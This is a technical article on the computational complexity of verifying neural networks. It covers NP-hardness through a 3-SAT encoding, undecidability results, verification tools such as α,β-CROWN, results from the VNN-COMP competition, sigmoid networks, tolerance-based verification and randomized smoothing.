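The network stores the part of the tape to the left of the current cell in one number and the rest, together with the internal state, in another. Each cell becomes a base-4 digit, with 1 standing for an empty cell and 3 for a full one. The cells 1, 0, 1 thus become 0.313 in base 4, which is 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64. Such a number x lies between 1/4 and 1/2 if its first cell contains 0, and between 3/4 and 1 if it contains 1. A continuous function can therefore read the first cell:

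ReLU(4x − 2) − ReLU(4x − 3)

For x = 55/64, this is 1.4375 − 0.4375 = 1. The network then removes the first digit by computing 4x − 3 = 7/16, which is 0.13 in base 4. Binary digits would not work, because 0.0111… and 0.1 are the same number in binary, so different tapes would have the same encoding.

The starting box also contains points that don't encode any tape, such as points with a coordinate of 0.6, whose first base-4 digit is 2. The network might map such a point into the target box even though the Turing machine never stops. To prevent this, Bournez and colleagues use the fourth number to record errors. In every step, the network measures how far the leading digits are from being valid, which gives 0.4 for a coordinate of 0.6, and keeps the largest error so far. The target box contains only points whose fourth number is 0. A ReLU network can't avoid the problem by first converting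 all points into valid encodings, because any continuous function from a box to the valid encodings is constant.

The complexity of the reachability problem depends on the number of steps that the network may take:

- If the problem gives a limit in unary, it is NP-complete.
- If the problem gives a limit in binary, it is NEXPTIME-complete.
- If there is no limit, it is undecidable.

With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable even if the starting box is a single point, so the input is completely known. Approximating the network's smallest reachable output with an error below 1/4 is also undecidable.

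The simulation depends on exact arithmetic because removing a digit multiplies the number by 4, along with any error in it. A rounding error of 10^-12 grows to about 1 within 20 steps. With b-bit numbers, the network has at most 2^(4b) states, so an algorithm can decide reachability by following every starting point until a state repeats.

Verification is NP-complete even for ordinary ReLU networks with four units per layer and a single step, so making a network narrow doesn't make it easy to verify. Bournez and colleagues expect, but have not proved, that the problem becomes easier if the network never moves two points further apart. Such a network couldn't read the digits of a number one after another, because that requires magnifying small differences.

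### Unlimited size and unlimited precision

The table collects the verdicts, which concern reachability for iterated networks and satisfiability for all others. "Exact" means arithmetic with rational or real numbers of any length, and "log n bits" means that the number of bits may grow with the logarithm of the text's length n.

| Network | Inputs | Arithmetic | Verdict | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
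| Graph classifier, ReLU | any graph, real labels | exact | undecidable | Sälzer and Lange |
| Graph network, truncated ReLU, sums over neighbours | any graph, colours | exact | PSPACE-complete | Benedikt and colleagues, 2024 |
| The same, with separate layers for sums over the whole graph | any graph, colours | exact | decidable | Benedikt and colleagues, 2026 |
| The same, with both kinds of sum in one layer | any graph, colours | exact | undecidable; decidable with outgoing edges only | Benedikt and colleagues, 2024; Benedikt and colleagues, 2026 |
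| Graph network, ReLU, sums over neighbours | any graph, colours | exact | undecidable; NEXPTIME-complete with outgoing edges only | Benedikt and colleagues, 2024 |
| Graph network, ReLU, also with sums over the whole graph | any graph, colours | exact | undecidable | Benedikt and colleagues, 2024 |
| Graph network, sums over neighbours | any graph | fixed-width | PSPACE-complete | *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* |
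| Graph network, also with sums over the whole graph | any graph | fixed-width | NEXPTIME-complete | *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout* |
| Transformer encoder | any text | exact or log n bits | undecidable | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Transformer encoder | texts up to a given length | exact | NP-complete (unary limit), NEXPTIME-complete (binary) | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Transformer encoder | any text | fixed-width | decidable, NEXPTIME-hard | Sälzer and colleagues |
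| State-space model | any text | exact or log n bits | undecidable | Alsmann and Lange |
| State-space model | texts up to a given length | exact | NP-complete (unary limit), in NEXPTIME (binary) | Alsmann and Lange |
| State-space model, diagonal | any text | fixed-width, constant number of bits | PSPACE-complete | Alsmann and Lange |
| Recurrent network, ReLU | any text | exact | undecidable | Bollig |
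| Iterated ReLU network, width 4 | points in a box, any number of steps | exact | undecidable | Bournez and colleagues |
| Iterated ReLU network, width 4 | points in a box, limited steps | exact | NP-complete (unary limit), NEXPTIME-complete (binary) | Bournez and colleagues |

Verification is undecidable only when the input or the number of steps has no limit and the arithmetic can handle numbers that grow with the input or the number of steps.

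The size of the numbers a network stores is not always a good guide to the second feature. Truncated ReLU networks on coloured graphs store only finitely many values, but verifying them can be undecidable because their units add up unlimited sums before truncating them. Fixed-width arithmetic limits these sums as well as the stored values. Verification can also be undecidable when the numbers grow slowly, since a logarithmic number of bits is enough for transformers and state-space models.

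The two features together don't always make verification undecidable. Four decidable cases in the table have both, and all of them are graph networks that lack some ability needed to simulate a program:

- If truncated ReLU layers sum only over neighbours, a node's value depends only on nodes a few steps away, and the network can't use this value to pass on large numbers.
- If no truncated layer mixes the two kinds of sum, the network can't compare a node's number of neighbours with the size of a group in the whole graph.
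- If truncated or ReLU layers use only outgoing edges, the network can't check how many edges arrive at a node. The ReLU networks must also not sum over the whole graph.

A network in the table's classes is therefore verifiable in principle if it lacks at least one of the two features. If it has both, whether it is verifiable depends on details such as the direction of the edges.

The test also assumes that the network has no other memory. A Turing machine has only finitely many internal states, so a fixed-width network that can read and write a file of unlimited size can simulate one. Whether such a system ever takes a forbidden action is again undecidable, even though every number in the network has a fixed number of bits.

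## What exact verification costs

The definition of formal verifiability sets no time limit. An algorithm that tries every pattern of active and inactive units in a ReLU network meets the definition, since it is sound and complete and always stops. But a network with 60 units has 2^60 patterns, and checking them all at a million linear programs per second would take about 36,500 years. Faster algorithms exist, but probably none is fast on every network.

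### Encoding a logical formula as a network

ReLU reachability is in NP because an activation pattern is a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. It is also NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Nobody knows of such an algorithm, and most computer scientists expect none exists.

The proof of hardness is a reduction from 3-SAT, the problem of whether some choice of "true" or "false" for each variable makes a given formula true. The formula is a list of clauses that must all hold, and each clause joins three variables or negated variables with "or". Sälzer and Lange use an example with four variables, here named A, B, C and D:

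(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D)

The network has one input per variable, written a, b, c and d. Each input lies between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for "true" and 0 for "false". The single hidden layer contains two kinds of unit:

- **Clause units** detect clauses that fail. The unit for the first clause computes ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which is 1 if all three variables are false and 0 if at least one is true. A negated variable enters as 1 − a instead of a, so the other two units compute ReLU(a − b + c − 1) and ReLU(b − c − d).
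- **Distance units** force the inputs to be 0 or 1. An input of 0.5 is neither true nor false, but linear inequalities cannot exclude it while allowing both 0 and 1. Each variable therefore gets two units whose sum, ReLU(1/2 − a) + ReLU(a − 1/2), is the distance of a from 1/2. Between 0 and 1, this distance reaches its maximum of 1/2 only at the two ends.

The output is the sum of the four distances minus the values of the clause units. It cannot exceed 4 × 1/2 = 2, and it equals 2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and no clause fails.

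| Input (a, b, c, d) | Sum of distances | Failed clauses | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | none | 2 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | first | 1 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | second | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | third | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | none | 0 |

The reachability property "some valid input gives the output 2" therefore holds if and only if the formula has a solution. In general, for n variables and m clauses, the network needs 2n + m units and the target output is n/2, so a program can construct the network quickly. A fast verifier could therefore be used to solve 3-SAT quickly.

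The reduction would fail without the distance units. For example, the formula made of the eight clauses formed by negating A, B and C in every possible combination has no solution, because every assignment violates one clause. But if a, b and c are all 0.5, every clause unit outputs 0, as if all the clauses held. The original 2017 proof by Guy Katz and colleagues added units meant to reject every input not close to 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange showed that these units accept every input between 0 and 1.

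Reachability is still NP-complete when a small error is tolerated, according to *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023). The network above shows why. If the formula has no solution, the output is at most n/2 − 1 for every valid input, because rounding each input to the nearer of 0 and 1 gives an assignment that violates some clause. The original inputs can only reduce that clause's penalty by lying away from 0 and 1, and they lose at least as much in distance as they gain. An algorithm that estimated the largest output with an error below 1/2 could therefore still determine whether the formula has a solution.

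### Which restrictions make it easier

The network for the formula has only one hidden layer and one output, and each constraint in its specifications involves one variable. Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem also stays NP-hard when each unit has at most two inputs with nonzero weights.

For any positive rational numbers c and d, the problem is NP-hard even if all weights and biases are −c, 0 or d, provided that some units may omit the ReLU. With the values −1, 0 and 1, for example, the hardness proof represents "true" as 1 and "false" as −1, and the condition 1 − ReLU(−a) − ReLU(a) = 0 excludes all other values of an input a. Storing each weight as −1, 0 or 1 to save memory therefore does not make a network easy to verify in the worst case.

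If the specifications can be any linear inequalities, two weight values, −c and c, are enough. The input specification then pairs each input x with a second input equal to −x. A unit that should ignore x gives both the same weight, so their contributions cancel.

Exact verification is easier when the network has few ReLU units. Twenty units have about a million activation patterns, so a program can check them all, however many inputs the network has. For any fixed limit on the number of units, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

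No exact verification algorithm is known for networks that also contain smooth units such as the sigmoid, so the running time can't be stated. Isac and colleagues proved that verification for a family of such networks is decidable if and only if the theory of the real numbers with the exponential function is. Tarski asked in the 1950s whether that theory is decidable, and the question is still open.

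### Networks with fixed-width numbers

A network that computes with fixed-width numbers has finitely many possible inputs, so verifying it is decidable by trying every input, but this is infeasible in practice.

Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, proved that verifying quantized neural networks is PSPACE-hard if specifications can refer to individual bits. Such a specification can combine numbers with the bitwise operations "and", "or" and "not" and check whether the results are equal. Deciding whether any numbers satisfy such a specification, with no network involved, is only NP-complete.

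Their reduction starts from formulas that contain both "for all" and "there exists", such as "for all A and B there exists a C that is true exactly if A and B differ". The right value of C depends on A and B, so a solution is a truth table. With the values of A and B in the order 00, 01, 10, 11, the table for C is 0110. A formula with k variables after "for all" needs tables with up to 2^k entries. A single number with 2^k bits can store such a table, and bitwise operations can check all the cases at once. In the example, A is the number 0011, B is 0101, and C must be 1 exactly where they differ.

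A network's arithmetic combines bits in different positions, which bitwise operations never do. For example, multiplying a number by 2 moves every bit one place. The hardness of verification also depends on how the bit width is written in the input. A width of 2^30 takes only 31 digits to write in binary, although every number in the network then has about a billion bits.

*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) argues that many people have misunderstood this result as showing that rounding itself makes verification harder. The paper proves that the problem is only NP-complete, for linear and bit-level specifications alike, if the network's weights are stored in the same format that it computes with. Guessing an input then proves membership in NP, because an input number has no more bits than a weight.

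The PSPACE-hardness applies when a network has exact weights and the bit width for computation is specified separately. The proof also needs a bit width exponentially larger than the length of its description. The richer specification language doesn't change the complexity class when the weights are stored in the format used for computation, according to a theorem by Alsmann and colleagues, so the language alone can't explain the extra difficulty, although they attribute it to the language. For a network stored in 8-bit or 32-bit numbers, the complexity class is therefore the same as with exact arithmetic.

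Problems in the same complexity class can still differ greatly in how hard they are to solve in practice. With real numbers, fixing the activation pattern leaves a linear program, which is easy to solve. With fixed-width numbers, the solution has to lie on a grid, and finding one is a form of integer programming, which is NP-complete. Rounding also turns each ReLU into a step function with many small steps. Henzinger and colleagues reported in 2020 that tools for rounded networks could only handle much smaller networks than tools that assume real numbers, although their own improvements made the tools for rounded networks up to a thousand times faster.

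### How verifiers skip most of the cases

NP-hardness means that some networks are hard to verify, but not necessarily all. Practical verifiers rule out many activation patterns with a single calculation. The most successful one, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound.

Interval arithmetic gave an upper bound of 2 for the max network on the square, although the network's largest output there is 1. Linear bounds do better because they track how each unit depends on the inputs. If a unit's sum z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then ReLU(z) is at most the height of the line through (l, 0) and (u, u), and at least αz for any α between 0 and 1.

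On the square, only the first unit of the max network can switch between active and inactive. Its sum x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so its value is at most (x1 − x2 + 1)/2. The second unit always equals x2 and the third is always 0. The output is therefore at most

(x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + x2 = (x1 + x2 + 1)/2,

which is at most 1.5 on the square. If the requirement were y ≤ 1.5, this one calculation would prove it for all eight patterns.

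To prove y ≤ 1, the verifier branches on the first unit. The bound is then x1 in one case and x2 in the other, so the proof needs two cases instead of eight. The saving is much larger in bigger networks. If a bound settles a case after ten splits in a 300-unit network, it covers all 2^290 activation patterns that agree with those ten choices.

The cost depends on the weights as well as on the function that the network computes. Suppose we replace the last two terms of the max network, which add up to x2, with

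ReLU(x2 − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − x2) + 0.5.

These terms also add up to x2, but now all three units can switch between active and inactive within the square. If the first unit is active, the best linear bound is only 1.25, so the verifier must split that case again, which gives three cases instead of two. A program called Relusplitter similarly turns stable units into unstable ones to generate harder test problems from old ones without changing what the networks compute.

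In α,β-CROWN, the α stands for the slopes of the lower lines, which the program adjusts to tighten the bound. The β stands for multipliers that let the bound use the constraints a split implies, such as x1 ≤ x2 when the first unit is inactive. The program processes many cases in parallel on a graphics processor, adds inequalities that tighten the bounds, and on smaller networks can hand the problem to an integer programming solver. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes the developers' description of a further step that discards parts of a case in which no counterexample can exist. This step more than halved the running time when they used it to verify that controllers are stable.

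### The yearly competition

The verification competition, VNN-COMP, tests verifiers on the same problems. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the verifier must prove the property or return a counterexample before the time runs out. Related instances form a benchmark, whose time limits may add up to at most six hours, enough for six one-hour instances or 100 instances of 3.6 minutes each. The organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost.

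A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and none for a timeout or "unknown". It loses 150 points for a wrong answer, which cancels out 15 correct ones. Tools get no extra points for finishing before the time limit. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, which gives a benchmark with 12 instances the same weight as one with 1,000.

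Ladner and colleagues report that 13 tools took part in the 2026 competition. The main track had 24 benchmarks, and α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of their 3,373 instances (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. PyRAT came third with 2,679.

These totals make exact verification look easier than it is. A benchmark entered the main track only if at least half of the participants voted for it. Almost a third of the instances come from a single benchmark of small sentence classifiers. α,β-CROWN solved all of these instances and 91% of the rest. A deliberately simple tool, which searches for counterexamples and then computes linear bounds without branching, solved 1,551 instances, so nearly half of the instances don't need branch and bound.

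| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Average time limit | Instances | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 | 186 |
| 3-SAT formulas | 100 to 35,000 | about 100 seconds | 100 | 100 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 200 | 123 |
| Image classifier for 200 classes | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 200 | 177 |
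| Image classifier VGG-16 | 138 million | 20 minutes | 18 | 18 |

The 3-SAT benchmark uses almost the same encoding as the hardness proof. Its formulas have up to 100 variables and up to five times as many clauses, so the largest networks can have 700 hidden units. Four tools solved all 100 instances. The formulas are random and small enough for specialised 3-SAT solvers to handle easily, so the result is consistent with the theorem, which is about the worst case.

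The vision transformers were harder, although the α,β-CROWN team had made them unusually small so that verifiers could handle them. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, but the team had removed most properties with counterexamples, so this benchmark can't show whether a tool claims to prove false properties.

The aircraft example in the first section comes from a set of 45 networks called ACAS Xu. Each has 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 ReLU units in six layers, which gives 2^300 activation patterns, or about 2 × 10^90.

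Most of these patterns never occur. If we fix the pattern of all earlier layers, the sums in the next layer are linear functions of the five inputs. Fifty such functions can cut a region into at most about 2.4 million pieces, so six layers can produce at most about 2 × 10^38 pieces, which is still far too many to check one by one.

The competition allows only 116 seconds per property. When Katz and colleagues first verified these properties, runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 instances within the limit, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47, and α,β-CROWN often needed only about two seconds. The small number of inputs helps because a verifier can also divide the input region into smaller boxes.

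### Where verifiers run out of time

Other networks of moderate size remain difficult to verify even after certified training, which adjusts a network's weights to make its robustness easier to prove. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each to check whether small changes to the pixels could change the label. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, 2,994 of the 60,000 queries (5%) timed out. These timeouts alone took about 35 days of computing.

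The rate was much higher for one model, a wide network for small colour photographs whose pixel values could change by up to 2 of 255 steps. It timed out on 14.33% of the images. A narrower network for the same task timed out on 6.58%:

| Network | Correct on unchanged images | Proved robust | Timed out | Possible range of true robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% to 72.62% |
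| Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% to 74.61% |

The narrower network seems more robust judging by the proofs, but the ranges overlap, so we can't tell which network is more robust. A developer who chose between them by the share of proved images might pick the one that is easier to verify rather than the one that is more robust.

Kaulen selected 60 of these queries for the competition, including some that had timed out. The best tool, again α,β-CROWN, solved 38 of the 60.

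### Verified networks and language models

The largest network in the competition, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters. All 18 of its instances test whether changes to one particular image can change its label. Some allow changes to a single pixel and others to all 150,528 input values. *Veriphi* (2026) reports a similar test on a model with 105.8 million parameters that plans the transport of aircraft parts. The verifier proved 4 of 10 sampled problems robust to changes of up to 5% in the problem data, taking 2.6 seconds per problem on average.

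Language models can be much larger. *TensorCommitments* (2026), a paper on checking that a provider ran the model it promised, includes experiments on models from OPT-125M, with 125 million parameters, to LLaMA2-70B, with 70 billion. OPT-125M is about the size of VGG-16, and LLaMA2-70B has about 500 times as many parameters. LLaMA2-70B was released in 2023, and some newer models are larger.

The number of parameters is a poor measure of difficulty. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved every VGG-16 instance but not every instance with a transformer a thousandth of its size. Language models are also hard to verify because the requirements that matter usually concern all texts of some kind, not small changes to one text, and the number of texts grows exponentially with their length. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound verifier that can only run the model and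 observe its answers may have to try every text. Verification then becomes practical only if the set of texts has a compact description that the verifier can use directly, such as a finite-state machine that recognises exactly those texts (a set with such a description is called a regular language).

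## Weaker guarantees when exact verification fails or costs too much

When exact verification takes too long, or no algorithm for it exists, we can often still get a weaker guarantee. One way is to limit the size of the input. Other methods cover the full set of inputs but may fail to prove true properties, ignore small differences in the output, or have a small chance of being wrong, so what a "yes" guarantees depends on the method.

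### Sound methods that sometimes give no answer

A sound but incomplete method such as interval arithmetic returns either "yes" or "don't know". Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2 on the max network's output over the square, so it can't prove even that the output never exceeds 1.5.

Cutting the square into two halves is enough to recover the proof:

| Part of the square | x1 − x2 is at most | x2 is at most | Output is at most |
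|---|---|---|---|
| lower half, x2 from 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| upper half, x2 from 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

Within each half, x2 varies by only 0.5, so ignoring the connection between the units loosens the bound half as much. Proving that the output never exceeds 1.01 takes 100 strips. That takes little computation with two inputs, but for an image with 784 pixels, halving the range of every pixel once gives 2^784 boxes.

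A "don't know" is not evidence that a network is unsafe. Suppose the output must never exceed 1.1. The max network meets this requirement, and Bollig's untidy network, whose largest output is 1.148, does not. Interval arithmetic gives upper bounds of 2 and 2.15, so it returns "don't know" for both. The bounds can also change even when the network's function does not. If we add two units to the max network, one contributing 100·ReLU(x2) to the output and the other −100·ReLU(x2), the output stays the same but the interval bound rises from 2 to 102.

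Loose bounds also get worse from layer to layer. Suppose a and b lie between 0 and 1. One layer computes u = ReLU(a + b) and w = ReLU(a − b + 1), and the next recovers a as (u + w − 1)/2 and b as (u − w + 1)/2, so the two layers together leave a and b unchanged. Interval arithmetic ignores the connection between u and w, so its upper bound on a rises from 1 to 1.5. After ten such pairs of layers, the upper bound is about 76.

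Incomplete methods are nevertheless standard in aviation. Urban and Miné explain that every tool for checking ordinary programs has to give up full automation, generality or completeness, because no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is correct. Astrée, which checks the C code of aircraft software for errors such as invalid memory accesses, gives up completeness. It analyses a simplified, larger set of behaviours that includes everything the program can do, so if nothing in that set causes an error, neither does the program. Astrée handles programs of a few million lines with very few false alarms, which engineers have to check by other means.

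When a sound method can't settle a property of a neural network, the usual alternatives are a finer split, an exact verifier or a search for a counterexample. A search can refute a property but not prove it, so it complements a sound method. Running both gives one of three reliable answers: "yes" with a proof, "no" with a counterexample, or "don't know". The simple tool that settled nearly half of the 2026 competition's instances worked this way.

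### Sigmoid and tanh units

Interval arithmetic also works for networks with smooth units. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = exp(z)/(exp(z) + 1), always increases, so if z lies between l and u, then σ(z) lies between σ(l) and σ(u). Exact verification is harder because a sigmoid has no straight pieces that would let us turn the network into linear programs.

We can still translate it into logic. Each unit with sum z and value y becomes the constraint

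(exp(z) + 1) · y = exp(z).

A sigmoid unit with input z and output y satisfies (exp(z) + 1) · y = exp(z). Since exp(z) + 1 is never 0, exactly one y satisfies this equation for every z. A tanh unit satisfies (exp(z) + exp(−z)) · y = exp(z) − exp(−z). Both equations are formulas about real numbers with addition, multiplication and the exponential function. An algorithm that decided all such formulas would therefore verify every sigmoid network, as Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Verisig*.

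Isac and colleagues proved the converse in 2023 for networks that may combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a less common function, NLReLU(z) = ln(ReLU(z) + 1). An exact verifier for these networks would decide the whole theory of the real numbers with the exponential function. The main step is to make a network query calculate logarithms. For a number x between 0 and 1, the query asks for inputs a and b with σ(a) = x and tanh(b) = x. Then

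a − 2b + NLReLU(x) = ln(x).

For x = 0.5, a is 0, b is about 0.549 and NLReLU(0.5) is about 0.405, which gives −0.693, the logarithm of 0.5. Logarithms also give multiplication, since for positive numbers c = a · b exactly when ln(c) = ln(a) + ln(b). The proof needs NLReLU, and Isac and colleagues left a proof without it to future work. For networks with only sigmoid and tanh units, their theorem therefore shows only that verification is decidable if the theory is.

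As of late 2026, it is not known whether the theory is decidable. In 1996, Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved that it is if Schanuel's conjecture holds, and Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026) gave a new proof under the same assumption in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*. The conjecture states that, for any n real numbers of which none is a sum of rational multiples of the others, there are at least n numbers among them and their exponentials that no polynomial equation with rational coefficients connects. For example, it implies that no such equation connects e and e^e. Macintyre and Wilkie also proved that the theory is decidable if and only if a weaker form of the conjecture holds. In November 2026, D'Aquino and Eterović still assumed Schanuel's conjecture without proof in *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel*.

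Number theory matters here because a network's output can exactly equal the limit it must not exceed. Suppose a network computes σ(x) + σ(−x) for x between −1 and 1, and its output must never exceed 1. The property holds because the output is always exactly 1. A verifier that cuts the range into pieces of width w gets an upper bound that is always above 1. The excess can be as large as w/4, because the sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4. The verifier therefore never finds a proof, and a search never finds a counterexample.

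As with the max network and the bound of 1, the problem arises only because the largest output exactly equals the bound. *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* (Hankala, Hannula and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result for formulas that use only strict inequalities. If such a formula has a solution, it has a rational one, which a search will find. The paper also shows that, for the exponential function, the question of whether allowing equations makes the problem harder is equivalent to Tarski's question.

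With a single hidden layer, we can avoid the problem by replacing exp(x) with a new variable t. In the example, σ(x) is t/(t + 1) and σ(−x) is 1/(t + 1), so they add up to 1. If the weights are rational, we can rescale the inputs so that every exponential is a constant times a product of whole-number powers of such variables. Ivanov and colleagues use this to turn the query into a formula about polynomials, and Tarski proved that such formulas are decidable.

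Their theorem requires the exponentials of all biases and of all rescaled limits on the inputs to be rational, which excludes almost every real case. By a theorem Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882, exp(q) is irrational for every rational number q except 0. But the condition is unnecessary. If the biases and limits are rational, all the constants are whole-number powers of E = exp(1/D) for some whole number D. If we treat E as unknown, Tarski's method turns the query into a list of intervals in which E must lie. The ends of these intervals are roots of polynomials with rational coefficients. By Lindemann's theorem, E is not such a root, so it never equals an end, and calculating enough of its digits shows whether it lies inside an interval. Verification is therefore decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, without any unproved conjecture. The argument fails for networks with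 a second hidden layer, which puts exponentials inside other exponentials.

Other activation functions can lead to undecidable problems. Real arithmetic with the sine function is undecidable, and Hankala and colleagues prove that it is also undecidable whether a network with sine units can be trained to a given accuracy.

### Verification up to a tolerance

If only exact equality causes trouble, it makes sense to avoid questions that depend on it. Bournez and colleagues define a version of reachability with a tolerance δ. Reachability is the question of whether some valid input leads into a target region, which for a safety requirement is the forbidden region.

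- If some valid input gives an output at most δ away from the region, the algorithm must return "reachable".
- If every valid input gives an output more than 2δ away from it, the algorithm must return "unreachable".

Either answer is acceptable between these two cases. Computer scientists call this a promise problem, because the algorithm only has to be right when the input is promised to fall into one of the two cases.

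Suppose that outputs of 1.2 or more are forbidden on the square, and that δ is 0.05:

| Network | Largest output | Distance from 1.2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max network | 1 | 0.2 | must be "unreachable" |
| Untidy network | 1.148 | 0.052 | may be either |
| Max network plus 0.16 | 1.16 | 0.04 | must be "reachable" |
| Max network plus 0.3 | 1.3 | 0 | must be "reachable" |

Only the last network breaks the requirement, so "reachable" means only that some output comes within 2δ of the forbidden region, not that a counterexample exists. "Unreachable" proves that the network is safe, as long as the algorithm always stops with one of the two answers, because it would have had to return "reachable" if any output were forbidden or at most δ away from being so.

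The gap between δ and 2δ lets the algorithm work with approximations. For the max network, every input in the square has a point on a 21 × 21 grid whose output differs from its own by at most 0.025, which is δ/2. The algorithm returns "reachable" if the output at some grid point is at most 1.5δ from the forbidden region. If the output of some valid input is within δ of the region, the output at its nearest grid point is within 1.5δ. If the outputs of all valid inputs are more than 2δ away, the outputs at all grid points are more than 1.5δ away. With a single threshold, an output exactly on it could not be classified from approximations.

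Such an algorithm doesn't depend on Schanuel's conjecture, but it can be very slow. For example, a grid with 21 values for each of 784 pixels has about 10^1036 points. Bournez and colleagues proved in 2026 that verification with tolerance is NP-complete for networks with at most six units per layer and sigmoid, tanh, GELU or most other common activation functions. Allowing tolerance therefore turns a problem that may be undecidable into an NP-complete one, like exact verification of ReLU networks.

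The hardness proof starts from ReLU networks with four units per layer and approximates them with smooth units. A short stretch of a smooth curve is almost straight, so a single sigmoid unit can pass on a number nearly unchanged. For example, 400 · (σ(0.01x) − 0.5) is about 0.99999 at x = 1. Four units carry the four numbers forward, and two more approximate the ReLUs one at a time. The remaining error stays within the tolerance. When a network is applied repeatedly to its own output and the limit on the number of steps is written in binary, the proof no longer works because the required precision is too high, and the complexity is an open question.

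A tolerance is meaningful only relative to the scale of the output. If we divide every output and the forbidden threshold by 1,000, the requirement stays the same, but all four networks in the table would then come within 0.05 of the forbidden region, and the algorithm would have to return "reachable" for each.

With several output conditions, the effect also depends on how we combine them. Isac and colleagues translate any combination of linear conditions into the single condition that one new output be at least 0. The conditions "a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0", for example, become

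−ReLU(−a) − ReLU(−b) ≥ 0.

With a tolerance of δ, a and b may both be slightly negative as long as their shortfalls add up to at most δ. The strict condition y < 0 becomes −ε − y ≥ 0, where ε is an extra input that may be any positive number up to 1. Under the tolerance, the rewritten condition no longer distinguishes y < 0 from y = 0. Isac and colleagues point out a different relaxation, which would allow a small error in the value of every unit.

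Tolerances are also useful when a network controls a machine. Ivanov and colleagues describe each sigmoid unit by a differential equation. The quantity σ(tz) is 1/2 at time t = 0, changes at the rate z · σ(tz) · (1 − σ(tz)), and reaches σ(z) at t = 1. Existing tools for machines whose motion follows differential equations can then analyse the network and the machine together. Ivanov and colleagues show that verifying the network itself is decidable in this form if all constraints may be off by a small amount. With these tools, they verified that one network drives an underpowered car up a hill and that another steers a quadrotor to its goal without hitting obstacles. Their method was slower on small networks than an integer programming solver that used straight-line approximations of the sigmoid, but its running time grew linearly with the number of layers, while the solver's grew exponentially.

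### Guarantees with a stated probability

Random tests can't prove that a network always has a property, but they can show that failures are rare. Suppose we draw 3,000 random inputs and the network passes on all of them. If it failed on 0.1% of inputs or more, it would pass all 3,000 tests less than 5% of the time. We can therefore be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 0.1% of inputs.

The untidy network's output exceeds 1 on about 12.8% of the square. Three random tests would all miss these failures about two times in three, but fifty would all miss them only about once in a thousand. If a network broke the bound only on a patch covering a millionth of the square, a million random tests would still miss it 37% of the time. Boetius and colleagues' branch-and-bound method proves limits on the share of inputs that fail, so its result does not depend on which inputs are sampled. But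 limiting the share of failures is a weaker guarantee than proving that no input fails. The share also depends on the distribution from which we draw inputs, and an attacker will not choose them at random.

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee about every input near a given one, but for a smoothed copy of the network. The smoothed copy makes many noisy versions of an image by adding independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation s to each pixel. It then runs the original network on each version and returns the most common label.

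Suppose that the network gives label A to a noisy version of the image x with probability p, which is more than 1/2. If we move from x to a nearby image, the noisy versions of the two images still largely overlap, so the probability of A can't drop suddenly. It drops fastest if the network's boundary between A and the other labels is a flat surface at a right angle to the direction in which we move. In that case, the boundary is at distance

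s · Φ⁻¹(p)

from x, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The smoothed copy therefore returns A for every image closer to x than this, whatever the network looks like inside.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so we estimate it. If the network returns A for all of 1,000 noisy versions, then p is at least 0.9931 with 99.9% confidence, because a smaller p would produce this result less than 0.1% of the time. Φ⁻¹(0.9931) is about 2.46, so if s is 0.25, the guaranteed distance is about 0.61. If the network returned A for all of 100,000 noisy versions, the guaranteed distance would be about 0.95.

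The method only has to run the network, so its size and activation functions don't matter, nor does it matter whether exact verification is decidable. The guarantee is still narrower than it may look:

- **It covers the smoothed copy.** Suppose that the network has a tiny spot around x where it returns B, while it returns A everywhere else. Noise rarely lands in the spot, so the smoothed copy returns A at x and we get a valid guarantee for A. The network itself returns B there. A developer who deploys the original network gets no protection from the guarantee, and one who deploys the smoothed copy has to run the network many times for every prediction.
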